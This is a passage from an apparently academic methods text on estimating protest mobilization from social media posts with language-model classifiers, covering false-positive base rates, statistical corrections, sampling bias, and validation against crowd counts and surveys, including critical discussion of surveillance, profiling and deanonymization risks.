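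The false positive rate was estimated from 600 comments, so it has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. At a true share of 1 percent, that uncertainty alone could put the corrected figure between about −10 and +12 percent. To get the corrected figure within half a point of the truth, the researcher would need roughly 270,000 hand-labelled posts from outside the category. Hand-labelling about 1,500 random posts and ignoring the classifier would be just as precise.

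These sums are illustrative. RoBERTa would probably produce fewer false positives on posts about cooking or football than on comments from activist forums. The false positive rate matters in relation to the true share. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has estimated the prevalence of rule-breaking content on Pinterest every day for over a year. They note that if 0.1 percent of content breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half the flags wrong.

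The Pinterest team therefore chooses prompts mainly to keep false positives down, even if that lowers recall. It applies the correction above once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. For RoBERTa at a true share of 1 percent, the false positive rate would be 99 percent of the measured share. Labelling errors tend to inflate the figures for rare categories, so the team treats a sudden rise as suspect. Before accepting the rise, it labels the same sample again and has experts check the items that contribute most to it. A researcher who sees a spike in calls to action could do the same in an afternoon.

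### Flagging individuals

False positives do more harm in a list of suspects than in a total, because each one puts a person under suspicion wrongly. Zhang and Pan (2019) built *CASM*, a system for finding offline protests in posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. When they read 20,000 random posts with location tags, they found one about a real protest. At that rate, a million posts would contain 50 about protests. A classifier with RoBERTa's error rates would find 30 of them and wrongly flag about 270,000 other posts, so only about one flagged post in 9,000 would be about a protest.

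The better classifier would find 45 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 1,000 other posts, so one flag in 23 would be right. For half of its flags to be right, its false positive rate would have to be about one in 22,000. To show that a classifier is that good, testers would have to check about 67,000 posts from outside the category and find no wrong flags.

The Weibo calculations combine figures that aren't fully comparable. RoBERTa's error rates are for English comments in activist forums, and the Weibo category is different from Pera and Aiello's. The Weibo category covers posts about contentious public events involving at least three people, so it includes a bystander's report but not a complaint or a petition. The estimate of one post in 20,000 is also uncertain, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 800,000 to one in 3,600. Even at one in 3,600, only about one in 1,600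 of RoBERTa's flags would be correct.

The argument has a more serious limit because someone looking for protesters doesn't have to search random posts. Zhang and Pan collected posts containing protest-related keywords. An agency could begin with the followers of a banned organization or with posts sent from near a planned march. If 5 percent of those posts were relevant, 98 percent of the posts flagged by the better classifier would be relevant. In practice the figure would probably be lower, because relevant and irrelevant posts are harder to tell apart once they have passed a filter. Zhang and Pan give the example of "My stomach is protesting; I'm so hungry", which contains the keyword "protest" but is irrelevant. Low base rates are therefore a good argument against scanning a whole platform for suspects, but they offer little protection to people in a group already being watched.

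Wrong flags also add up over a person's posts. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, someone who has written 1,000 innocent posts has a 63 percent chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors are independent. A list of everyone ever flagged would therefore include many people who were wrongly flagged because they post often. An agency could require several flags before acting, but the errors are probably not independent, which makes this less effective. For example, a classifier that misreads someone's running joke once is likely to misread it every time.

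### Correcting with a random hand-labelled sample

For population figures, hand-labeling a random sample of the posts under study and using it to correct the classifier's total is safer than borrowing error rates from another dataset. The level classifier's performance dropped sharply on podcasts, which shows how wrong borrowed rates can be.

One such method is prediction-powered inference. In the form that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives, the estimate is

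share in the sample according to people + λ × (share flagged in the whole collection − share flagged in the sample)

where λ is a number that sets how much weight the classifier gets. Take the invented sample of 1,000 posts from the first section, in which people found 5.0 percent calls to action and the classifier flagged 7.8 percent. Suppose the classifier flags 8.4 percent of the whole collection of a million posts. The sample evidently had slightly fewer calls than the collection, so the estimate should go up a little. With λ = 1 it is 5.6 percent, and with λ = 0, which ignores the classifier, it is 5.0 percent. The most precise choice here is about 0.5, which gives 5.3 percent.

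*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the classifier, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone. The gain in precision depends on the classifier. In the example, the margin of error falls from about 1.4 points to 1.1, as it would with about 600 more hand-labelled posts. With RoBERTa and a true share of 1 percent, the gain would be equivalent to about five more hand-labelled posts.

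Researchers who want to compare groups or test explanations need a version that works in a regression. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) proposes design-based supervised learning. Experts label a subset of the posts, chosen so that the researcher knows each post's probability of selection. A statistical model then learns to predict the expert label from the language model's label and other information about the post. Each post starts with its predicted value. If experts labelled the post, the method adds the expert label minus the prediction, divided by the probability of selection. Suppose experts label one post in ten, and one of these has a prediction of 1 but an expert label of 0. Its value becomes 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.1 = −9. This value makes no sense as a label for one post, but it cancels the errors on the nine or so similar posts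 that no expert read. The researcher then runs the regression on the adjusted values.

Skipping the correction is risky even when the labels are accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with labels that were 90 percent accurate, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. The large number of posts makes the interval narrow, but labeling errors shift it away from the true value. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested uncorrected intervals on several real tasks, and all of them missed the true value.

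The correction needs more expert labels than some reported results suggest. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that design-based supervised learning with only 25 expert labels gave intervals that contained the true value more than 86 percent of the time on all 17 tasks tested. This is impressive, but short of the intended 95 percent. A sample that small would also be little use for a rare category, since 25 random posts may well contain no example of it.

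Sampling posts unequally helps measure rare categories. Dobi and colleagues give a higher chance of selection to posts that another model scores as risky, then give those posts less weight in the estimate to compensate. On Pinterest, this put 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking items into the sample. In a simulation, it made the confidence interval 46 percent narrower, although favouring risky posts too heavily made the interval wider again. A mobilization researcher could oversample flagged posts in the same way, as long as unflagged posts keep some chance of selection. Otherwise, the sample would contain none of the calls to action that the classifier misses.

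Labels from a language model may add little once a project has plenty of human labels. Baumann and colleagues found that, with 1,000 human labels, using those alone gave the best balance between false and missed findings. A team that combines the two should keep the model's probabilities, not just its yes-or-no answers, since *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this choice can materially affect precision.

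All of these methods correct the machine's labels towards the human ones, so they can't correct errors that come from a bad codebook. Egami and colleagues also exclude cases where the posts of interest aren't available when the experts do their labelling, so a labelled sample of this year's posts cannot correct next year's figures. Nor can any of these methods correct for people whose posts are not in the collection.

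### Who is missing and who counts twice

Posts from a single platform can leave out most of the population. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 adults in the United States between January and June 2026 and found that 18 percent use X and 25 percent use Reddit. X users are also younger and more often male than the population as a whole. The platform reaches 31 percent of adults under 30 but 7 percent of those 65 and over, and 23 percent of men but 14 percent of women. Even if measured perfectly, a rise in calls to action on X could therefore reflect mostly what young men are doing.

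Having an account is also different from posting. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2026) compared national election surveys from 2020 and 2024 and found that casual users were withdrawing while the most partisan people kept posting. Törnberg also reports that visits and posts on both X and Facebook fell by nearly half, and that the partisan balance among people who post on X swung by more than 70 percentage points, from Democrats towards Republicans. In the 2026 Pew survey, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to use X (20 and 19 percent), so a researcher who checked only who uses the platform could easily miss an imbalance among those who post.

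Censors and users delete some posts before anyone collects them, and people who fear surveillance may not post at all. Zhang and Pan conclude that censorship did not greatly reduce the number of protest posts they found on Weibo. But their system misses protests in Tibet and Xinjiang, where fewer people use social media and internet controls are stricter. They also expect data gathered soon after an event to contain more than data gathered much later. If possible, a researcher should collect posts as they appear and check later which ones are gone, because mass deletions can otherwise look like a movement losing support.

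Platforms and their users can also close off data. In 2023, many Reddit communities went private to protest against changes to the interface that outside programs use to collect posts. Pera and Aiello left out private communities whose names did not reveal their subject, so their dataset of collective action is missing some communities that had gone private as a form of collective action. Access also influences which platforms researchers study. Bluesky is attractive for research because it makes its full stream of public posts available, but only 4 percent of US adults used it in the first half of 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025).

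Counting posts gives too much weight to accounts that repeat themselves. A program that posts the same call a thousand times adds a thousand to the total. Researchers often remove near-identical posts to deal with this, as Pera and Aiello did when they expanded their training data. But movements often give supporters a text to copy, and if a thousand people each post it, removing duplicates would discard real participation. Counting each account once per day would be a better compromise, though it doesn't help against someone who runs many accounts.

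Posts written by language models are harder to filter because each can be worded differently. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) examined 673,127 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and labelled nearly 17,000 of them (2.5 percent) political. In a community called "gotv", a common abbreviation for "get out the vote", 68 percent of posts were political propaganda. A researcher knows to expect AI agents on Moltbook. If the same posts appeared on Reddit, a classifier that reads only the text would correctly count them as mobilization, but the researcher would be wrong to report the number of posts as a number of people.

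### The Los Angeles fires on Bluesky

Several of these problems occur in *Place and Political Behavior Online during the Los Angeles Blaze*, which examines whether people near the January 2025 fires were more likely to express participation than people far away. The researchers collected all Bluesky posts available from mid-December 2024 to the beginning of May 2025. A language model picked out 36,073 posts about the fires, and the researchers kept the 17,119 that dealt with politics, economic concerns, solidarity or the causes of the fires. Their percentages are therefore shares of fewer than half of the posts about the fires.

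The table gives the share of each group's posts that the model classed as participation. The next column applies the correction formula to that share, using the error rates of zero-shot Llama 3 on the Reddit test set (recall 0.66, false positive rate 0.20). The Bluesky model's error rates are unknown, so this column shows how much the correction could matter and is not an estimate of the true shares.

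| Users' location | Posts classed as participation | After correction with Reddit error rates | Users who wrote at least one post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 34% | 30% | 20.9% |
| Elsewhere in California | 25% | 11% | 14.1% |
| Elsewhere in the United States | 24% | 9% | 7.2% |
| Abroad | 30% | 22% | 7.6% |

The published figures form a U shape, with participation highest among the nearest and the most distant users. The correction shows that if the model's error rates were the same for all four groups, the real contrast would be larger than the published one. But the error rates may well differ, because the groups wrote about different things. Political commentary made up about half of the posts from the two middle groups, compared with 35 percent of posts from Los Angeles and 37 percent from abroad. If the true share were 20 percent everywhere, a false positive rate 12 or 13 points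 higher for Los Angeles posts than for posts from the rest of the country would be enough to create the whole ten-point gap. Hand-labelling a few hundred posts from each group would do much to settle the question.

Location is uncertain too. The researchers inferred it from users' profiles and recent posts and succeeded for 54 percent of users. People who mention where they live may differ from those who don't. The method also risks circularity, because a post such as "I'm sorting donations at a shelter in Pasadena" (an invented example) reveals both a location and an action. People who took part locally might therefore be easier to place in Los Angeles than neighbours who only posted opinions. This could partly explain why the model classed participation posts as reported action twice as often for local users as for users abroad.

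The study also shows that the result depends on whether one counts posts or reposts. Participation made up a smaller share of reposts than of original posts in every group. The researchers clustered users by who reposted what, and found a "viral" cluster with 29 percent of the users, whose posts received 49 percent of all reposts. Only 16 percent of the posts written in this cluster expressed participation. A typical reader of Bluesky may therefore have seen less mobilization than the share of posts suggests. In their work on Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues address this problem by weighting each item by how many times people saw it. That would suit a study of what audiences see, but a study of how many people are mobilizing should count authors.

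Bluesky's users lean left, and the U shape describes how one group of them talked during one disaster. It may or may not appear on other platforms. The researchers also say that neither posts nor a user's place in the network shows that anyone mobilized offline.

### Inferring traits and identities

Survey researchers' standard remedy for unrepresentative samples is to reweight them. Suppose people under 30 write half of the posts in a collection but make up a fifth of the adult population. If 8 percent of their posts and 2 percent of older people's are calls to action, the raw share is 5 percent. Weighting each age group by its share of the population gives 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 percent.

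To do this, a researcher has to know how old the writers are, and social media users rarely say. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) proposes having AI models estimate traits such as age and gender from profiles and posts, so that researchers can see whose views the posts represent. *PoSSUM* (2025) also estimates opinion for the whole population. It uses multilevel regression with post-stratification, which estimates an answer for each combination of traits, such as young women in Ohio, and then weights these estimates by each group's size in the population. The paper acknowledges that selection effects probably remain. Giving more weight to the few pensioners on X doesn't correct for differences between them and pensioners who have never used it.

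Errors in the inferred traits carry over into the weights. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested three models and found that GPT-4o was less accurate for conservative users than for others, while OpenAI's o3 was more accurate for them. A smaller model based on Llama 3 did not identify any conservative accounts correctly. Weights based on inferred politics would depend heavily on the model. The models were also about as accurate for suspended accounts as for active ones, which suggests that they were guessing largely from usernames.

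The same inferences can be used to profile individuals. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, sampled about 1,000 active members each from a conservative and a Democratic Reddit community, and had GPT-4o guess each person's side from comments on subjects other than politics. Guesses based on a person's comments in a single community were poor, with a macro F1 of 0.61 where chance is 0.50. Combining each person's comments and relying on the model's most confident guesses raised the score to 0.80. Comments about religion or economics revealed more than comments about sport or music.

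That result is for committed partisans in a sample split evenly between two sides, whereas supporters of a protest movement may be 2 percent of a platform's users. A score of 0.80 in an even sample means roughly that a model identifies 80 percent of supporters and wrongly includes 20 percent of everyone else. If it did the same on a platform where 2 percent of users were supporters, only about one in 13 of the people it identified would be a supporter. Still, Lee and colleagues show that avoiding political subjects online does not reliably conceal a person's politics.

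Pseudonyms offer less protection than they used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the directly identifying details from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names, then had an AI agent try to identify them. It named 251 of them, 226 correctly. The researchers say these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts because their owners had not been trying to hide. They also warn that governments could use the technique against dissidents and activists.

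Base rates matter here too, because most accounts an agency examines may have no match in its files. A system can compensate by naming someone only when it is very confident. In a separate experiment on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system would still find at least 9 percent of true matches with 90 percent precision. They base this on about 5,000 test accounts without a match. The system must have made no false identifications among them, because even one would have reduced the precision to about 4 percent. But zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 0.06 percent, and at that rate fewer than 2 percent of the identifications would be right. The danger is much better established where matches are common, for example when an agency already suspects that an account belongs to one of 50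 people.

Correctly identifying a writer also doesn't fix an error in flagging the post. If an agency ran the better classifier on random Weibo posts and then identified every flagged writer without error, 22 of every 23 people on its list would be there because of a post that wasn't about a protest.

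## Checking the figures against what people did

Correcting a classifier's errors gives a better count of posts, but it doesn't show whether anyone marched. To find out, researchers compare the posts with an independent record, such as a crowd count or a survey. A measure has criterion validity if it agrees with an independent record of the same thing. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the posts may be a poor guide to behaviour, the record may be wrong, or the two may describe different things.

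### Records of participation and their errors

Crowd estimates usually come from people with a stake in the number. *News and Geolocated Social Media Accurately Measure Protest Size Variation* (Sobolev, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which police and organizers agreed on a protest's size only 21.7 percent of the time. For a rally on Kaluga Square during the Russian protests of 2011–2013, Rogers and colleagues list estimates of 8,000 from the police, 30,000 from bloggers, 50,000 to 60,000 from a member of parliament and 100,000 to 120,000 from opposition politicians.

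A constant bias in crowd figures has little effect on a comparison over time. If the police always report half the true crowd, the correlation between posts and police figures is the same as it would be with the true crowd sizes. The comparison becomes less reliable when the bias changes, for example if the police understate only the largest opposition rallies, or if the researcher uses police figures for one month and organizers' figures for the next.

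Population surveys also reach people who stayed at home, but they find few participants, and some respondents misreport what they did. *Faces in the crowd* (Barrie and Frey, 2021) gives an example of each problem. A survey that asked Egyptians about the 2011 uprising found only 97 participants. In a survey about Ukraine's 2004 Orange Revolution, 18.6 percent of respondents said they had taken part, which would amount to 7.4 million people and is almost certainly too high. After a failed protest, or where people fear punishment, respondents are more likely to hide that they took part.

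Researchers who interview people at a protest know that their respondents attended, but they learn nothing about people who stayed away. They also need time to prepare. In a European project that covered 92 demonstrations, researchers contacted police and organizers at least two weeks ahead, which would be impossible for a protest that breaks out overnight.

Location data show where people were without relying on their memory or honesty, but a phone's location doesn't show whether its owner was a protester, a police officer or a vendor. Tweets with coordinates link a person's words to a place, but they are scarce. Of 3.8 million tweets that Barrie and Frey collected from the day of the 2017 Women's March in the United States, 17,120 included a location, fewer than one in 200.

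### Climate tweets and environmental habits

In *Twitter climate discourse as a signal of pro-environmental behaviors*, Maggioni and three colleagues, including Aiello, compared the output of Pera and Aiello's classifier with people's reports of their own behaviour. They assigned 331,020 tweets about climate change, posted between January 2017 and October 2019, to 185 regions of the European Union. Many of the locations came from users' profiles, with a median error of 24 km.

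The data on behaviour came from the 2019 Eurobarometer, a face-to-face survey of about 1,000 people in each EU country. Respondents said which of 14 actions they had taken in the past six months to protect the environment, such as recycling, avoiding the car, saving energy at home and buying environmentally friendly products. The average across regions was 3.25 actions. The survey averaged only about 150 respondents per region, so the regional figures are noisy.

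The table shows how several features of the tweets correlated with the average number of actions. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. The third column gives the relationship with education and social class held constant, on a similar scale. A different classifier detected "social support", which means encouragement, empathy or practical help.

| Feature of a region's climate tweets | Correlation with actions | With controls | Regions |
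|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets per inhabitant (logarithm) | 0.506 | 0.356 | 185 |
| Share scored as activist | −0.227 | −0.133 | 173 |
| Share scored as social support | −0.256 | −0.230 | 154 |

People in regions with more tweets about climate change reported more environmental actions. Counting only tweets that accepted climate change did not strengthen the relationship, so the volume of tweets probably reflects attention to the subject more than agreement. It may also reflect how many people in a region use Twitter, which the researchers could not adjust for because they could not obtain the total number of tweets.

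The activist share is closer to what a mobilization researcher would want to use, but it correlated weakly and negatively with action. Alone, it explains about 5 percent of the variation between regions, and adding it to education and social class raises the explained variation from 30.4 to 32.1 percent.

The way the researchers chose their cutoff makes the result look more certain than it is. They tried counting tweets as activist if they scored above cutoffs ranging from the 50th to the 99.9th percentile, and chose the 95th because it gave the strongest correlation. They did not adjust the reported significance levels for this search. With both controls, the coefficient of −0.133 is only about twice its standard error, which would barely pass the usual test even if they had fixed the cutoff in advance. However, the correlation was also negative and significant at the 80th percentile. It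 would be cleaner to choose the cutoff using half of the regions and calculate the correlation on the other half.

The missing regions may also have affected the correlation. Twelve of the 185 dropped out of the activism analysis, probably because they had no tweets above the cutoff. (The support analysis used a stricter cutoff and lost 31.) If so, a region with 20 tweets either drops out or has at least one activist tweet, a share of at least 5 percent. The regions with the fewest tweets would therefore tend to show high activist shares simply because they have so few tweets. These are probably also regions with little climate discussion per inhabitant, where people reported fewer actions, so dropping regions with no activist tweets could produce a negative correlation even if activist talk had nothing to do with behaviour. Controlling for tweets per inhabitant and leaving out regions with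 fewer than a few hundred tweets would show how much of the correlation remains.

Domain shift is another possible cause, since the classifier was trained on Reddit comments, which are longer than tweets and written differently. But if its errors were the same in every region, they would push the correlation towards zero without changing its sign. They could turn a positive relationship negative only if they differed between regions. That could happen if, for example, the classifier detects campaign groups' slogans more easily than ordinary users' plans, and campaign groups write most of the climate tweets in regions where few other people discuss the subject. Hand-labelling tweets from regions with high and low activist shares would test this.

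Even a perfect classifier's results might not match this survey's. Pera and Aiello's definition of collective action is broad enough to include recycling, but people can recycle because the city collects their glass every week, without calling on anyone to act. The classifier also flags mobilizing language on any subject. Attendance at climate marches or membership of environmental groups would be a fairer comparison.

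The regional averages do not show whether people who write activist tweets act more or less than their neighbours. Suppose activists make up 10 percent of region A and report six actions each, while everyone else there reports two. The regional average is 2.4. In region B, activists make up 5 percent and also report six actions each, but everyone else reports four, so the average is 4.1. Activists do more than their neighbours in both regions, yet the region with more activists has the lower average.

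Finally, the difference between talk and action may be real. Maggioni and colleagues suggest that people have less need to urge others on where environmental habits are already normal, and that some activist posts are an easy form of expression that leads to no action offline. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. In comparisons between regions, a high share of activist posts is therefore not evidence that people are doing more for the environment, but the negative correlation is too fragile to show that they are doing less.

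### Calls to action and rallies in Russia

Rogers and colleagues used a record that fits calls to protest better: attendance at rallies during Russia's Bolotnaya protests, named after a square in Moscow. The eight types of call they counted were:

- calls to join a protest
- calls for broad change in society
- instructions for a particular event
- calls to spread information
- calls to become active or organize groups
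- announcements of the writer's own plans that are meant to draw others along
- suggestions of joint action
- statements that people should do something

The count excludes rhetorical questions, demands addressed to opponents, opinions about proposed actions and notices that only mention a possibility, such as where to download a leaflet. Several of the types it includes aren't appeals to attend a rally. "Invite foreign press and TV" counts as much as an appeal to come to the square tomorrow, although only the second should affect the size of the crowd.

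The researchers ran their best classifier, which had an F1 of 0.78, on 91,000 posts from protest groups on the Russian social network VKontakte from December 2011 to July 2013. They then compared the monthly number of calls with attendance figures from Russian Wikipedia and found a correlation of about 0.4, which they describe as moderate.

That period has only 20 months, so even if the months were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.72. Protest months tend to come in runs, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers also entered zero for months without attendance data, which treats a missing record as a month without protest.

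The paper also doesn't report the correlation between attendance and the total number of posts. Protest groups presumably post more of everything around a big rally, including photographs and arguments about what went wrong. If the total number of posts also correlated with attendance at 0.4, the classifier would have added nothing.

The relationship between online activity and protest may have changed during the period. Before the "March of the Millions" on 6 May 2012, average likes and reposts rose ahead of protests and fell afterwards. After the march, online activity stayed high, but no larger protests followed. Rogers and colleagues attribute the change to new laws against protest. This is plausible, since harsher penalties deter people from marching more than from clicking "like". But they inferred the change from a chart without testing it, and exhaustion or a loss of hope could have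 produced the same pattern. Either way, a correlation from a period when protest was fairly safe may not hold once the authorities start punishing it.

### The size of the Women's March

Sobolev and colleagues avoided disputed crowd estimates by using phone locations. A data broker supplied locations for just over 10 million people in the United States on 21 January 2017, the day of the Women's March. For each city with a known march, the researchers removed people travelling in vehicles, divided the city into cells about 150 metres wide, and counted the people in the most crowded 1 percent of cells. These cells were close to the march locations organizers had announced. Because the phones are only a sample, the counts show which cities had larger marches, not how many people attended.

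They compared this record with news reports and with three measures from Twitter. The simplest counted the accounts in a city that used one of three march keywords between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m. The other two used image recognition, one to count faces in protest photographs and the other to count accounts that posted such photographs. The table gives correlations with the phone record across 155 cities, taken from the supplementary tables of Sobolev and colleagues.

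| Measure | March size per inhabitant | Total march size |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts using a march keyword | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| News reports | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Faces in protest photographs | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Accounts posting protest photographs | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The figures in the right-hand column are higher, but a city's population correlated with total march size at 0.72, about as well as the best Twitter measure. Large cities have more marchers and more tweets, so almost anything that grows with population will appear to measure protest. Correlation with march size per inhabitant is a harder test, and the keyword count still did well on it.

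All four measures overstated the size of small marches and understated the size of large ones, relative to the phone record. This can occur even if neither Twitter nor the newspapers are biased, because when two standardized measures correlate at 0.64, a city two standard deviations above average on one will typically be only about 1.3 above average on the other. If we treated Twitter as the truth, the phone record would show the same pattern.

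The Women's March was an easy case because it was one of the largest mobilizations in American history, participants shared a few well-known hashtags, and they had little reason to hide that they were there. Sobolev and colleagues did not classify posts by participation level, so their result supports counting people who mention a protest while it is happening. It doesn't show that counting calls or intentions posted weeks earlier would work as well.

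### People known to have attended

A good estimate of a crowd's size can still come from an unrepresentative part of the crowd. Barrie and Frey found 2,569 Twitter users whose tweets placed them within a kilometre of a Women's March route in ten cities. For Washington, they compared these users with two surveys of the marchers. Men made up 28.5 percent of the Twitter users but only 14 to 16 percent of the people surveyed. The most common age group was 19–29 on Twitter and 40 or over in the surveys. (A program had guessed the age and gender of the Twitter users, which may account for part of the gap.)

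Barrie and Frey also read 2,750 tweets with original photographs from Washington that day and judged that protesters had taken 1,125 of the pictures. They excluded material such as news reporting and possible stock images. Sobolev and colleagues had assumed that anyone who tweeted a protest photograph was at the protest. The low share taken by protesters may help explain why the number of accounts posting photographs was the weakest measure in the table.

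Posts alone may not separate people who march from those who only sympathize. *Social Networks and Protest Participation* (Larson, Nagler and colleagues, 2019) compared 764 Twitter users who attended the Paris march after the January 2015 killings at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* with 764 who were elsewhere in Paris at the time. All the users in both groups had used popular hashtags about the attack, so a count of those hashtags would not have distinguished them. But more than 80 percent of the comparison group had no Twitter ties to one another, against 40 percent of the marchers, according to *You're More Likely to Protest if Your Friends Are Protesting, Too* (2020), a summary from CSMaP, the researchers' centre at New York University.

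Friends may have persuaded each other to go, or they may have become friends because they already shared the same politics. Some of those who tweeted from elsewhere in Paris may also have joined the march without tweeting from it. Still, the result fits the Dutch peace movement, where sympathizers who attended usually knew others who were going. People often don't mention in their posts whether they know others who are going.

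Smith, Piwek and colleagues (2023), in *Digital traces of offline mobilization*, used the text of tweets to predict who had attended the People's Vote March against Brexit in London in October 2018. Their classifier predicted attendance with 80 percent accuracy from 7,592 tweets that 759 users posted on the day. How good that accuracy is depends on what share of those users had attended.

People at the march used their phones to arrange logistics and tell others they were there, so the classifier largely detected participation already under way. For 209 users, the researchers also measured whether posts expressing harm, threat, anger and collective action had grown more intense over the year before the march, and found no link with attendance. Users who received more likes on their relevant posts were more likely to have attended. The researchers conclude that this approval is key to mobilization,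 but committed campaigners may both attract more likes and go to more marches.

The work came out of the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), which the British security and intelligence services partly fund. CREST's *Digital traces of offline mobilisation* proposes using the algorithms to detect potential unrest and to estimate crowd sizes for first responders, but warns against using them to limit lawful protest. It also says the traces can show that people "are, or will be" attending. The evidence for "will be" comes from the 24 hours around the march. That might help manage a crowd on the day, but it is no basis for naming likely protesters weeks ahead.

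### Choosing a record

The record should cover the same behaviour, people, place and period as the claim. The table suggests a starting point for some common claims.

| Claim | Suitable record | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to protest rise and fall with turnout | Crowd estimates from the same source throughout | Whether the source's bias changed |
| One city's protest was larger than another's | Phone locations or news estimates, per inhabitant | Whether population predicts size equally well |
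| People who announce that they will go do go | A follow-up survey of the same people | Who did not answer, and false claims of attendance |
| Marchers post differently from other supporters | Locations or photographs from the march | Whether the located users resemble the crowd |
| Online activism reflects habits among the public | A population survey about those habits | Whether the posts concern the same habits |

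Official results, where they exist, can be better than any of these. The study of Facebook posts before American union elections could use the vote itself. Where every available record is doubtful, two with different weaknesses are more useful than one. If posts track both the police figures and the organizers' figures, the result doesn't depend on which source one trusts.

The researcher should also compare the classifier's figures with a simpler measure, such as the total number of posts about the subject. If the classifier's figures match turnout no more closely than the total does, the classifier may still sort posts correctly, but it isn't needed for estimating turnout.

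Noise in a record limits how strongly any measure can correlate with it. If half of the variation in a set of crowd estimates is random error, even a perfect count of participants would correlate with them at only about 0.7. A correlation of 0.5 could then reflect a fairly good measure, though it would be disappointing against a very accurate record.

The number of cases matters as much as their quality. To estimate a correlation of 0.4 to within about 0.1, a researcher needs roughly 270 independent cases. Collecting them at one a month would take more than 22 years, so comparing many cities is usually better than following one movement over time.

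## Telling a change in behaviour from a change in who is posting

Suppose that in March 100 of a forum's 1,000 users report taking part in a protest. By April, 500 of the other 900 have left, and the same 100 people again report taking part. The participation rate has doubled from 10 to 20 percent, although nobody's protest behaviour has changed.

An unrepresentative platform can still show a real trend if its mix of users stays the same, but here the mix changed. To show that people changed their behaviour, a researcher has to observe the same people at least twice and measure them in the same way each time. Attributing the change to an event also requires a comparison group of similar people whom the event did not affect. Suppose participation among a movement's followers rises from 20 to 25 percent after its leaders are arrested, while participation among followers of a similar movement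 elsewhere rises from 20 to 24 percent over the same period. The arrests then probably account for only about one percentage point of the increase.

A comparison group also helps when the researcher has picked accounts at an unusual moment. Accounts chosen because they posted many calls to action in one month will, on average, post fewer the next month, even if nothing happens in between.

### Splitting a trend

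If "stayers" are the users present in both periods, the change in the overall rate is the sum of three parts:

- the change in the stayers' own rate
- leavers' share of the first period's users × (stayers' rate − leavers' rate in that period)
- newcomers' share of the second period's users × (newcomers' rate − stayers' rate in that period)

In the forum, the stayers' rate was 20 percent in both months. The leavers were half of the March users and none of them took part, so their departure added 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, which is the whole rise. If 125 of the 500 stayers instead take part in April, and 500 newcomers arrive, of whom 150 take part, the overall rate is 27.5 percent, up 17.5 points from March. The stayers' change in behaviour accounts for 5 of those points, the departures for 10 and the newcomers for 2.5.

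Aggregate figures can even move in the opposite direction from the behaviour of the people they cover. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) found that the average Reddit comment became shorter between 2007 and 2014, even though comments within each yearly cohort of users grew longer after an initial drop. This can happen when newer users write shorter comments and make up a growing share of the total.

Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, applied a similar split to political comments on Reddit. The share posted in far-left and far-right communities rose from 2.8 percent in January 2015 to 24.8 percent in November 2016. Users who first commented on politics in 2016 wrote 38 percent of that year's political comments. If these new users had been only as polarized as the average user of 2015, the year's rise in polarization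 would have been less than half as large. Existing users also changed their behaviour, but large individual shifts were uncommon. At the peak, 11.3 percent of users showed such a shift over twelve months.

Some of those "new" users had been on Reddit for years but had never discussed politics. They may be the most interesting people in a study of mobilization, because a silent sympathizer who starts urging others to march has changed in the way the researcher wants to detect. The formula counts that person as a newcomer, and an analysis limited to stayers leaves them out. Checking whether a newcomer's account was already active elsewhere on the platform will identify some of these cases.

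### False trends from words, rules and models

A measure can also drift while the people stay the same. Stewart and Eisenstein (2018), in *Making "fetch" happen*, studied how new words spread and die out on Reddit. If supporters start calling their marches "picnics" (an invented example), a count based on a fixed word list will fall even if they discuss the marches as often as before. Hashtag counts have a similar weakness. During the 2013 protests over Gezi Park in Istanbul, use of the movement's hashtags fell steeply after the first days. But Budak and Watts (2015), in *Dissecting the Spirit of Gezi*, point out that people who had already signalled their interest may have dropped the hashtag to save space in a 140-character tweet.

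Moderation changes whose posts are in the data. *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen for Politicians, Journalists, and a Sample of Partisan Users on Twitter and Reddit* (2023) traces part of the partisan hostility on Reddit to an influx of right-wing users after 2016, and the later ban on many of them also affects the figures. An analyst who compared the months before and after such a ban could easily mistake the removal of hostile users for people becoming more civil.

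A model update can also look like a change in behaviour. If 5 percent of posts are calls to action and recall stays at 0.80, a new version that raises the false positive rate from 2 to 4 percent will flag almost a third more posts. Rescoring the whole collection with one version removes this problem. But slang changes, and that version may classify posts more accurately in some years than in others, so the researcher still needs hand-labelled samples from each period.

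### Designs in use

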